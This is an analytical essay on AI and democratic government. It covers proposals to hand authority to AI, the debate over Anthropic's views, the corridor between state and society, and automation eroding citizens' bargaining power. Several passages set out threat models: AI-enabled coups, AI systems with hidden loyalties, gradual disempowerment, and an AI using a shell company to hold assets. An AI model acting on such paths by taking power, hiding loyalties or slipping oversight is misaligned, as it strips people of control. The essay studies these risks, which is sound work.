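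Forethought's essay describes sharing power with AIs instead, by giving them basic political rights. It uses this idea to answer the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people. Vast numbers of digital minds with their own interests may one day exist, and on the present course they might have no say, which would exclude far more beings than a handover would. But if excluding them would be wrong, that only justifies giving them a share of power, not the final say over everyone else.

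Giving AIs even a share of authority could be dangerous. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that states and powerful companies control AI systems so completely that they can rewrite them, and would quickly create digital minds to vote in their interests. If each copy of a model had a vote, a company running 60 million copies in a country with 50 million human voters would control a majority, even though the AIs would appear to be governing.

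### The self-driving car

Supporters of handing authority to AI often compare government to driving. Mills reports their argument that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. The comparison is a good one for many decisions. For example, a patient has little reason to insist on a human radiologist if software reads scans more accurately.

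However, a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Crash statistics can't show where the passenger should go, even if they show that the car is the safest way to get there. Voters make a similar choice when they decide whether to spend more on pensions or on schools. An AI that made this choice for them would be setting the government's goals as well as working out how to meet them.

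Citizens have more reason to care how a government reaches its goals than passengers have to care which streets a car takes. An AI told to halve crime might improve the street lighting or imprison thousands of people without trial, so somebody has to decide which methods are acceptable. If people keep that decision as well as the choice of goals, they will still be doing most of what parliaments do.

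The evidence for an AI government would also be much weaker than the evidence for the self-driving car. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles on average. Self-driving cars that were just as dangerous would have only a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance would be a good reason to think them safer. Suppose also that human governments allow a global catastrophe once a century on average. An AI government that was no better would still have a 74 per cent chance (e⁻⁰·³) of avoiding one for its first thirty years. It would need to go 300 years without a catastrophe to provide equally strong evidence.

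The demonstrable superiority that the case for a handover requires is therefore easier to establish for some tasks than for others. Within a few years, AI could be shown to treat a common disease better than doctors do, because there would be millions of patients to compare. But that would be too little time to prove from experience that it was better at preventing rare catastrophes, the task for which people would be most tempted to give it sweeping powers.

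### What people would give up

Teslo complains that even the hopeful visions leave people very little self-determination. People would live comfortably in "a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She doesn't see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or at what point most of humanity would consent to living in one. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once AI had permanently displaced their work.

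If enough voters change their minds today, they can remove the government. Under "God", people couldn't change course against the AI's wishes even if they all agreed. A handoverist could reply that most people have almost no influence over their civilisation's direction now, and Brennan's point about the weight of a single vote supports this. But that point is about voters as individuals, and a handover would take away the power they have together.

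One of the critics' main examples comes from "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei suggested that in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". *All Watched Over* (2026) acknowledges that he was deeply uncertain about this idea, but objects that it makes AIs into parents who provide for their human children and decide how to reward or punish them. The comparison may understate the problem, because parents normally expect their authority to end when their children grow up.

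In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) reads Amodei's essay in much the same way. He wrote it partly because of a friend who asked Claude to find a faster way through the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never raced through the game before, but had a new world record after a couple of days of typing requests. The record was real, though Claude had done most of the work that usually makes a record an achievement. People who received good laws from an AI might feel something similar, since they would have the benefits of good government without having governed themselves. Whether that is a serious loss depends on whether self-government matters apart from its results.

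### Amodei's denial

Amodei's views became the centre of the argument on 25 November, when Mills reported that many people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should take over some decisions from humans. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees agreed that humanity would hand over authority safely, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people shouldn't accept a handover, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither had named Anthropic.

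Mills also collected remarks by Amodei himself, who had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That doesn't quite answer the question, since an AI could fully respect human oversight and still accept whatever authority people gave it.

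Amodei replied the same day. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed handing government to AI, but said that giving it more agency in particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, is often clearly desirable and will save many lives. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses and AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

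The distinction between tasks and government is useful. A tax office could automate every assessment while parliament continued to set the rates, but an AI that set the rates would be governing. Most of the remarks Mills collected concern tasks. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because a government might decide to go to war and leave an AI to decide whom to kill. The passage about rewards is even harder to reconcile with the denial. Amodei offered the idea only as a possibility, and said the AI's judgements could derive from human values. But deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do, so by Amodei's own standard, an AI that distributed a society's resources would be governing.

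Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz thought the denial matched everything else Amodei had said in public. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a 2023 Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted it had gone through full corporate approval. He also called the Axios story's framing uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write software already lets it make some decisions. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, answered that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders of Anthropic had been much more explicit. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, though Parekh lists him among those who expect one, which doesn't mean he wants it.

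Both sides had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before, and its rivals stood to gain if customers and politicians thought it wanted machines to rule. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had already said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Nobody has reliable figures on how common the view is. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote and was judging from conversations, and people who talk to a writer about handover aren't a random sample. Williams repeats the estimate as the share who *support* handover, but Teslo had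 counted several versions of the view, and by Parekh's account some of the people she describes are only resigned to it. The share who want AI to rule could be much smaller.

### Looking for a stable alternative

Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without facing the difficult questions behind them or changing their products. Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went somewhat further than a slogan by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would keep building smarter AI, because they think it can give people more power over their own lives, but would not let it get too far ahead of people.

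Mowshowitz summarises a more detailed idea from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. People would use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and stay ahead of any that were misaligned, so that no misaligned AI became strong enough to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think this will succeed on the present course, because AI is improving too fast. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

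Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. He isn't recommending a handover. He thinks most of the companies' leaders have nothing better to offer, though they know people don't want one, and that they talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work it out later, perhaps with AI's help.

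His challenge is strong, and neither OpenAI's limits nor Barak's cap meets it yet, because each lacks a way to stop a company or country that ignores it. But failing to find a stable plan in a few years doesn't prove that none exists. A handover to AI has to meet the same challenge. It would need an AI that everyone had good reason to trust and a way to deal with people and governments that refused to obey it. Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two in charge. That spreads power more widely, but it also keeps the competition that pushes people to let their AIs act without asking.

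Refusing to build superintelligence is similarly unstable, because any company that stops alone gives up its lead to those that continue. Teslo told a reporter that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they don't feel able to stop by themselves. They are in the position of Hardin's herders, and his "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" would suit them. A parliament could impose it on companies in its own country, but stopping a foreign rival would take a treaty. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to start by reporting to the government how much of the relevant work they have already automated. Without such reports, the companies could hand much of their own decision-making to AI before any parliament had debated doing the same.

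## Representative government with new limits on power

To stop AI companies from handing their decisions to machines, a parliament would need a state strong enough to inspect and overrule those companies. Citizens would then need a way to stop the state from using the same powers against them. People who want representative government to survive think elections, parliaments and courts can still meet both needs, but only if countries rebuild their checks on power for a time when AI does much of the state's work.

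### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. The state has to keep order, enforce contracts and provide services. Society, meaning citizens and the organisations they form, has to be able to resist the state and make demands of it. They call the state "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for the sovereign. A "despotic Leviathan" overpowers society, and an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to protect anybody. Free countries occupy the corridor between them, where a "shackled Leviathan" is powerful but society keeps it under control.

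A country stays in the corridor only if its state and society grow stronger together. Suppose each scores 5 out of 10 for strength, and liberty survives only while the scores are within two points of each other. A technology that adds three points to either one alone ends liberty. If it adds three to both, the country stays free and gets a more capable government. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

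*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to score countries on both scales over their histories. Britain and the United States become strong on both, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave the corridor because their states dominate. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends at about 3.2 on each. The scores match the book well, with the clearest disagreement over Colombia. The AI places it in the lower part of the corridor, but Acemoglu and Robinson consider it a "Paper Leviathan", a state that exists more in its laws than in practice. The overall match is weak confirmation, because language models have probably learned about the book from their training data.

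The theory also describes the past better than it predicts the future. It includes no way to measure the corridor's width, so nobody can use it to calculate how much surveillance a country can allow and still stay free.

### How AI could push a country out

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. It notes that technology has upset the balance before. Factory work brought many people together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Early twentieth-century democracies adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining.

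AGI could strengthen the state by making society more "legible", the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how easily a government can see what people are doing. Police now mostly look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could watch every camera all the time. It could also replace many of the officials who carry out a minister's orders. Bullock and colleagues expect more agencies in which software makes the decisions and hardly any staff deal with the public. Unless such an agency deliberately spreads control, a few people at the top will run all of it.

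They still want governments to use AI, because a more capable state can also be fairer. The American tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, since their returns are easy to check automatically. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Better AI could take their circumstances into account and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

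AGI could instead weaken the state. People could use it to invent false identities or set up financial arrangements too intricate for officials to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also do too much for any government to track. Electronic payments have both strengthened and weakened states. They helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, but Bitcoin gave money launderers new options.

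Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already suggested in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that the danger of a weak state would come first. He expects AI to spread much faster through private firms than through government, leaving liberal states weaker than the societies they govern. If AI then began to undermine their authority, he thinks these states might resort to totalitarian controls. A country could therefore leave the corridor because its state was too weak, then cross to the other side as the state became too powerful.

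Constitutional rights could make the imbalance worse. Hammond imagines a lie detector that is 99.999 per cent reliable. The Fifth Amendment protects Americans from being forced to incriminate themselves, so the police couldn't make a suspect take the test. American employers can't lawfully require it either, but that ban would be almost unenforceable if software could detect lies from a secret recording of someone's face. If a limit on surveillance applies only to the state, or can't be enforced against firms, surveillance moves to firms instead of ending.

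Hammond wants governments to adopt AI themselves, give up functions that AI makes obsolete, and negotiate a new social contract. He doesn't think a weak state makes people free. Switzerland and Afghanistan both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but the Swiss cantons are autonomous within a working federal order.

The evidence that governments adopt AI slowly is mixed. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software identified bogus firms, which inspectors confirmed didn't exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure. But most of the American federal employees in the Ernst & Young survey already used AI regularly. Both findings are compatible with Hammond's view, because using a chatbot often is much easier than reorganising an agency around AI.

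His historical evidence supports the later clampdown more than the initial weakness. He cites research on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. In a later part of *AI and Leviathan*, he compares AI to the printing press, which led to civil wars before it helped produce the modern nation-state. He told the Center for Humane Technology that he expects a similar transition, but one "much more compressed in time".

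### Whether to build it

Defenders of democracy can also ask whether a democracy should allow AGI at all. Seth Lazar, a philosopher (not the Lazar who criticised Mittiga), and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, ask this in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They complain that public debate has been about "guardrails" for a technology that a few companies have already decided to build. They think the public should have to "greenlight" AGI before it is built, because it would transform everybody's life.

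Lazar and Pascal think consultation is not enough, because the company still sets the agenda. When the public's answers conflict with tens of billions of dollars of investment, Lazar and Pascal expect the investment to take priority. If voters chose to develop AGI, the two would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones, much like the public AI that Schneier and Sanders propose.

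Lazar and Pascal argue that even AGI that did exactly what people asked could end democracy. People would first let it carry out tasks because it did them better. Then they would let it choose the tasks, and eventually its own priorities would become the government's. Nobody would have to seize power or vote for a handover. They add that decades of research on automation show that people who supervise a machine can't be relied on to step in at critical moments, so people might fail to control a system even if they could in principle.

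They offer human cloning as proof that societies can decline a technology, but the comparison with AI is weak because no company had invested tens of billions of dollars in cloning people, and a country that banned it didn't fall behind its rivals militarily. Their demand for a public decision doesn't depend on this comparison, and it has become more urgent. In early 2024 they could call existing AI far from general in almost every respect, which is no longer true of systems that do a day's skilled work unaided.

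On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for human control to be permanent. He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He said AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, a prospect that CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and on four guardrails:

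- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and Burnham hopes to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" along these lines.

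The guardrails don't specify which humans should have control. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy the first guardrail, and none of the four expressly limits how a government may use AI. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but China and Russia belong to the G20, so a compact that all its members signed could hardly require free elections. His proposals address the risk of AI escaping human control, while the corridor mainly concerns how people use the AI they control.

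### Ball's programme

Dean Ball runs a small team at OpenAI that works on this second problem. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says the team is asking how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it. He rejects the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will take over. Like the American founders, he wants centers of power to check one another so that none can dominate the rest. He prefers this to scattering power as widely as possible. He thinks a society has too little balance if one company controls the economy or if any malicious person can easily harm millions.

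Ball gives six principles, which he admits are in tension:

- People should keep their autonomy and opportunity in using AI, even at some cost to security or growth.
- They should be responsible for misusing it.
- Governments should act collectively only against a small class of serious risks, and as modestly as possible.
- The law should favour individuals and small organisations over central power where it can.
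- Human institutions should continue to direct world affairs, even if they change greatly.
- When an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, it must be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. But people should be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

The last principle contains a conflict. Giving each AI agent a sealed record of its owner, which only a court could open and only after serious harm, could ease it. Bullock and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss "identity escrow" and access to private data under well-defined circumstances.

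Ball is more concrete in his interview with Berruezo, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026). He thinks AIs that act independently in the economy are probably inevitable, but wants the law to bar them from owning property. He would also restrict their control of land and buildings and their ability to alter the physical world on their own. He says governments should work out how to slow AI development if they need to, without using this as an excuse for a "hugely tyrannical power grab". A slowdown of six to twelve months, for example, might give researchers time to make models easier to monitor.

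A ban on AI ownership would stop an AI from getting rich in its own name, though it might still find a person or a shell company to hold the assets. The ban would not stop a human owner from using obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Ball calls concentration of power the primary issue, but he only mentions possible remedies, such as redistributing wealth or changing liability rules. His employer is one of the companies that stronger measures would restrain, so the programme will be more convincing if it eventually proposes them.

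### Checks on a state that uses AI

The most ordinary check would limit automated enforcement. In 2022 Tesla had to recall a version of its driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs. It had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions and rarely get into trouble. Bullock and colleagues use the case to show how "perfect enforcement" can turn a tolerable law into a harsh one. Suppose a driver rolls through 200 stop signs a year, the fine is $150 and the police catch one offence in 2,000. The driver pays $15 a year on average, but would pay $30,000 if cameras caught every offence.

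A legislature could require a fresh vote before an agency automates the enforcement of an old law. Members would then have to decide whether they wanted the rule enforced every time, and could reduce the fine or rewrite the rule. They could also require that a named official approve serious penalties and that people have a quick way to appeal. Hammond's lie detector shows why such limits need to cover information the state buys from private companies. Otherwise an agency could pay for surveillance it had no authority to carry out.

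Soldiers and police can check a government's power by refusing unlawful orders, and AI could either destroy or strengthen that check. When hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If an illegal mass arrest needs 1,000 officers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 per cent (0.99^1,000). If 1,000 copies of one AI replace the officers, they will probably all react the same way, so the chance that none exposes the plan could be close to 99 per cent.

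But if developers trained that AI to refuse unlawful orders, all 1,000 copies would refuse. This can be compatible with human oversight, because an AI can openly decline to act without deceiving anyone or resisting being switched off. Someone would have to decide which orders are unlawful, however, and an AI that decided this alone would have a veto over an elected government, which would hand it a small amount of political power. It would be safer to give the AI a short list of orders, such as detaining opposition politicians or postponing an election, that it must refer to a court before acting. A government that disliked the court's rulings could still retrain the AI, so any change to it would need another institution's consent, and inspectors would have to confirm that the approved version was the one in use.

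Courts and legislatures would need AI of their own to keep up. Carvao (2025) imagines a 2028 in which AI legal agents paralyse the courts with appeals and counter-appeals. Government agencies could overwhelm them too. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions a month and judges can review 50, they see 5 per cent of its work, but that share falls to 0.05 per cent if the agency automates and makes 100,000. With AI, a court could search all the decisions for a suspicious pattern, such as an unusual number of refusals in districts that voted for the opposition, and judges could then hear the cases that mattered.

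Bullock and colleagues expect AI to also help legislatures audit the executive better and preserve expertise that they now lose when staff leave. Each branch would have to choose and pay for its own systems, because a court that used a ministry's AI would see only what the ministry allowed. Judges would also have to keep making the final decisions, or court oversight would become another way of transferring authority to machines.

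Wide access to AI would strengthen society directly. A tenant could use it to contest an eviction, and a local newspaper could read every contract its council had signed. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) distinguishes spreading superintelligent AI among the public from putting a democratic government in charge of it. If everyone had a personal AI, they could use it to protect their interests. But Dickens doesn't think this will happen automatically and would prefer to pause development.

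Even with wide access to AI, a citizen with one assistant would be at a disadvantage against a ministry running a million. Wider access would also increase the risk of an absent Leviathan, since the same assistants could help criminals. Dickens adds that spreading AI increases the catastrophic risks that come from competition.

### "Parchment barriers"

Ball takes an obvious objection to the constitutional view from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would be enough to stop people who wanted more power. For example, in 2025 the US Congress lost much of its power to constrain the president, by the measure of Nord and colleagues, although nobody amended the constitution.

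That happened while the government still depended on human officials. Ball argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, police, civil servants and taxpayers to cooperate, and that this need has given the public its bargaining power. If machines can fight, administer and produce the state's revenue, a ruler may no longer need to bargain, and people could lose control even if they keep voting. Dickens writes more bluntly that after superintelligence, people will have only the civil liberties its controllers allow.

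This objection is much stronger against some checks than others. A court with excellent AI could prove that a ministry had broken the law, but it couldn't make the ministry's drones obey the judgment. Drones trained not to fire on crowds would act as a check without a court judgment, provided that nobody could retrain them in secret. Constitutions would therefore have to divide practical control over the machines as well as legal authority. For example, the executive, the legislature and the courts might each hold a key, with two keys required to change any armed system's instructions. A would-be dictator would then have to capture two institutions instead of one, but might still do so by appointing loyal keyholders or threatening the existing ones, as rulers have often done with judges.

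Written limits also make it easier for people to resist together, a benefit that Madison's phrase leaves out. If a constitution requires an election in November and the president cancels it, everybody knows on the same day that the president has broken the rules. But people still need some power to act on that knowledge, such as the ability to strike or withhold taxes, and AI could weaken these powers.

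Defenders could reply that Dickens assumes too few groups would control powerful AI. If several states, companies and agencies had it, and none could defeat the others, they might respect the law to avoid fighting one another. Ball wants roughly this balance, and Magna Carta is a precedent. English barons were able to force it on King John in 1215 because they had armies, but the charter did little for unfree peasants, who lacked that power. A balance among the owners of AI would protect ordinary citizens only if those citizens kept some power of their own.

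Timing is therefore crucial. Voters and legislatures can still impose divided control while governments depend on human soldiers and taxpayers. If they wait until that dependence has ended, they will need the permission of whoever controls the machines. They may also have little quiet time to act. Ball remarks in *The Silent Consensus* that much AI policy will probably be made amid one urgent problem after another, such as the software flaws that AI exposed in October 2026. Bullock and colleagues want governments to rehearse for such failures and to try out new institutions locally, where a bad design would do less harm.

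## The view that power, not design, decides what follows

Ball and Dickens both fear that voters will lose influence over a government that no longer needs their work. Other writers go further and argue that democracy spread mainly because rulers had come to depend on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If automation ends that dependence, the design of assemblies, markets or constitutions may matter much less than who controls the machines.

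### Why rulers shared power

Before they wrote about the narrow corridor, Acemoglu and Robinson explained democratisation as a bargain. A small elite rules, and everyone else can threaten it with strikes, riots or revolution. The elite can repress them or share power by extending the vote, and it chooses whichever leaves it better off.

Suppose the elite would lose 30 by sharing power, mostly in higher taxes, and 50 by using repression, through strikes and mutiny. It would then be 20 better off sharing power. If machines did most of the work and policed the streets, so that the elite would lose only 10 by using repression, it would be 20 better off refusing to share power.

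People accept votes as a guarantee because votes are harder to take back than a temporary tax cut. The tax cut might cost the elite only 5, which looks better to them than either choice, but a crowd is dangerous only while it is in the streets, and the elite can raise taxes again once people have gone home.

Some reformers described their aims in similar terms. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who widened the franchise in 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, quotes the remark in a review of research on why democracies arise and last, but doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries where many people own guns aren't noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but overthrowing Muammar Gaddafi still required NATO aircraft. But gun ownership is a poor test of the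 bargaining model, because strikers don't need guns and mutinous soldiers already have the government's weapons.

Von Knebel gives more weight to employers' need for educated workers and governments' need for soldiers. He also thinks the rich came to fear democracy less as inequality fell and wealth became easier to move abroad. He considers automation a greater danger to democracy than any single new weapon or surveillance tool because it threatens most of these supports at once.

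### Garfinkel's odds

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asks whether democracy will still be common in a thousand years. He starts with the historical record alone. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Trends of that length can reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted a few centuries, and European witch-hunting took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel admits that other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer. He doesn't count how often such trends reverse, so this part of his argument mainly shows that two hundred years is too short to justify confidence that democracy will last.

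His second argument uses Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In farming societies, the rich owned land, which a democratic government could easily divide among the poor. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial elites therefore had less to fear from voters than landowners did. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because workers lived close together in cities and states needed mass armies.

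Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines might put down protests. If most people lived on welfare while a few lived on investments, voters might demand far more redistribution. Employers would also stop benefiting from public schools, which now supply them with skilled staff. Garfinkel sees the period between industrialisation and automation as one in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

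He originally gave an 80 per cent chance that, a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people would live in proper democracies. After readers commented, he lowered this to 65 per cent and called the number "mostly made-up". He assumed that at least a million people would still exist and largely govern themselves, so the estimate leaves out futures in which AI rules. It is also compatible with democracy thriving for several more centuries.

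Garfinkel mentions two ways automation could help democracy. First, it might make everyone so rich that elites would care less about redistribution. In the earlier example, if sharing power felt like a loss of only 5, the elite would share it even when repression meant a loss of just 10. Second, machines could count votes and enforce the law in ways that later politicians would find hard to corrupt, though a dictator could use the same machines to make a dictatorship permanent.

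### Losing influence without a coup

In Garfinkel's account, elites remain in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people in general, perhaps including elites, could lose influence through many small decisions that each seem sensible. This is a broader version of the drift that Lazar and Pascal fear in government.

The process could begin in the economy as companies replace workers with cheaper AI. People would then earn less, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Culture could change too, as AI systems write more of the news and entertainment and become companions to more people. Until now, an idea could spread only if people cared to repeat it, but AI systems could pass ideas to one another.

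Governments, meanwhile, come to need fewer people. At present a government can't harm the public too much without antagonising its soldiers and police, who come from that public. AI would weaken that restraint. It might also let the authorities predict a protest and stop it before it put pressure on them.

Each of these losses makes the others worse. Imagine a country that raises 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. As companies automate, that share falls to 10 per cent, and a few AI companies pay most of the rest, so ministers listen to them more carefully. The companies ask for lighter regulation, which speeds up automation, while AI-written news makes the change seem normal, so fewer people object.

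Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing the AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the burden of supporting people onto the state. People who had lost their economic power would rely on the government to look after them just as it was losing its practical reasons to do so.

People could also keep their votes but lose control over what they want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support but may later change its mind about policy. If 80 per cent of voters support the old policy, the elite has to win over more than 30 per cent of the electorate to reverse it. If only 52 per cent do, just over 2 per cent is enough. The elite therefore has a reason to keep the public evenly divided, and AI lowers the cost of the persuasion needed to do so. With two rival elites the result is less certain, because each may prefer to unite the public behind its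 own position and shut the other out.

The model doesn't show that real elites behave this way, but rulers already use persuasion to reduce their need for force. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a review of research on authoritarian government, modern autocrats often manipulate information because it takes fewer resources than repression and preserves an appearance of democracy. They still use threats and harassment to deter opponents early. A country ruled this way might never abolish elections, and would end up closer to Crouch's post-democracy than to an open dictatorship.

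### Coups that need fewer people

Power could also change hands suddenly. A coup usually needs many soldiers and officials to help, or at least to stand aside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could remove that need. Foreign enemies, insiders at the companies that build the machines, or leaders already in office might gain control of them. A group outside the government might build its own force. Once in power, a dictator with completely loyal machines could put down any uprising.

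Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and small groups with sole access to the most capable models. They recommend that governments and AI companies agree on rules against such systems, have outsiders audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to advanced AI.

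These recommendations count against the bleakest version of the power view, that no design can make a difference. Rules that stopped any one leader from controlling a country's drones would change who held power, if somebody imposed them in time.

### The evidence from oil

Oil states give a rough idea of what happens when governments can fund themselves with money that few people work to produce. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences.

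Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using records from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They found no such effect over the long run, and some signs of the opposite.

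In "The Big Oil Change" (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross went back to Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but only after many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies controlled most of the oil industry in poorer countries and kept much of the profit.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes more from rulers receiving wealth directly than from that wealth needing few workers to produce. Most AI profits now go to private companies and their shareholders, so the comparison with oil would become much closer if a government owned the industry or could take its profits at will.

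Oil is also better evidence of how dictatorships survive than of how democracies fall. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, and it still is one. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 but no longer is one, and it is unclear whether oil helped or hurt its democracy. Von Knebel cites research in which oil-based economies were more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule, so Norway may not be typical.

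### Soldiers and the vote

Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Governments needed huge armies, and the vote was one way to compensate people for risking their lives. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million.

But wars change many things at once, including who works in factories and which governments survive, so the timing doesn't prove that the need for soldiers was the cause. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without conscripting them. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, but from 1849 to 1918 it weighted their votes by how much tax they paid.

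The end of conscription is a more useful test. If states gave people the vote in return for military service, countries that stopped drafting their citizens should have become less willing to let them vote. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States in the early 1970s, and neither has gone back to a narrow franchise. The need for soldiers may have helped people get the vote, but it evidently isn't the only reason they keep it. Both countries still have human armies, though, whose soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd.

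### Facial recognition in China

Repression used to take an enormous number of people, but AI could now do much of the watching. In *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* (2026), the economist Lionel Page notes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. At the same ratio, the United States would need more than five million.

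The best evidence that AI already makes repression easier comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. Local security agencies bought noticeably more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest.

That pattern alone doesn't show that protests lead to purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can keep protesters at home but otherwise has no obvious effect on whether officials buy facial recognition. When they looked only at unrest that the weather predicted, they found about the same increase in purchases.

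The researchers then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest in places whose security agencies had already bought more security AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. The reduction therefore probably came from the security AI itself rather than from some general advantage of places that buy a lot of technology.

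Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of the staff they hired worked at desks. This is close to the fall in the cost of repression that the bargaining model depends on. The purchases also helped the industry. A company had produced about 49 per cent more software two years after its first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, and some of that software was for ordinary commercial customers.

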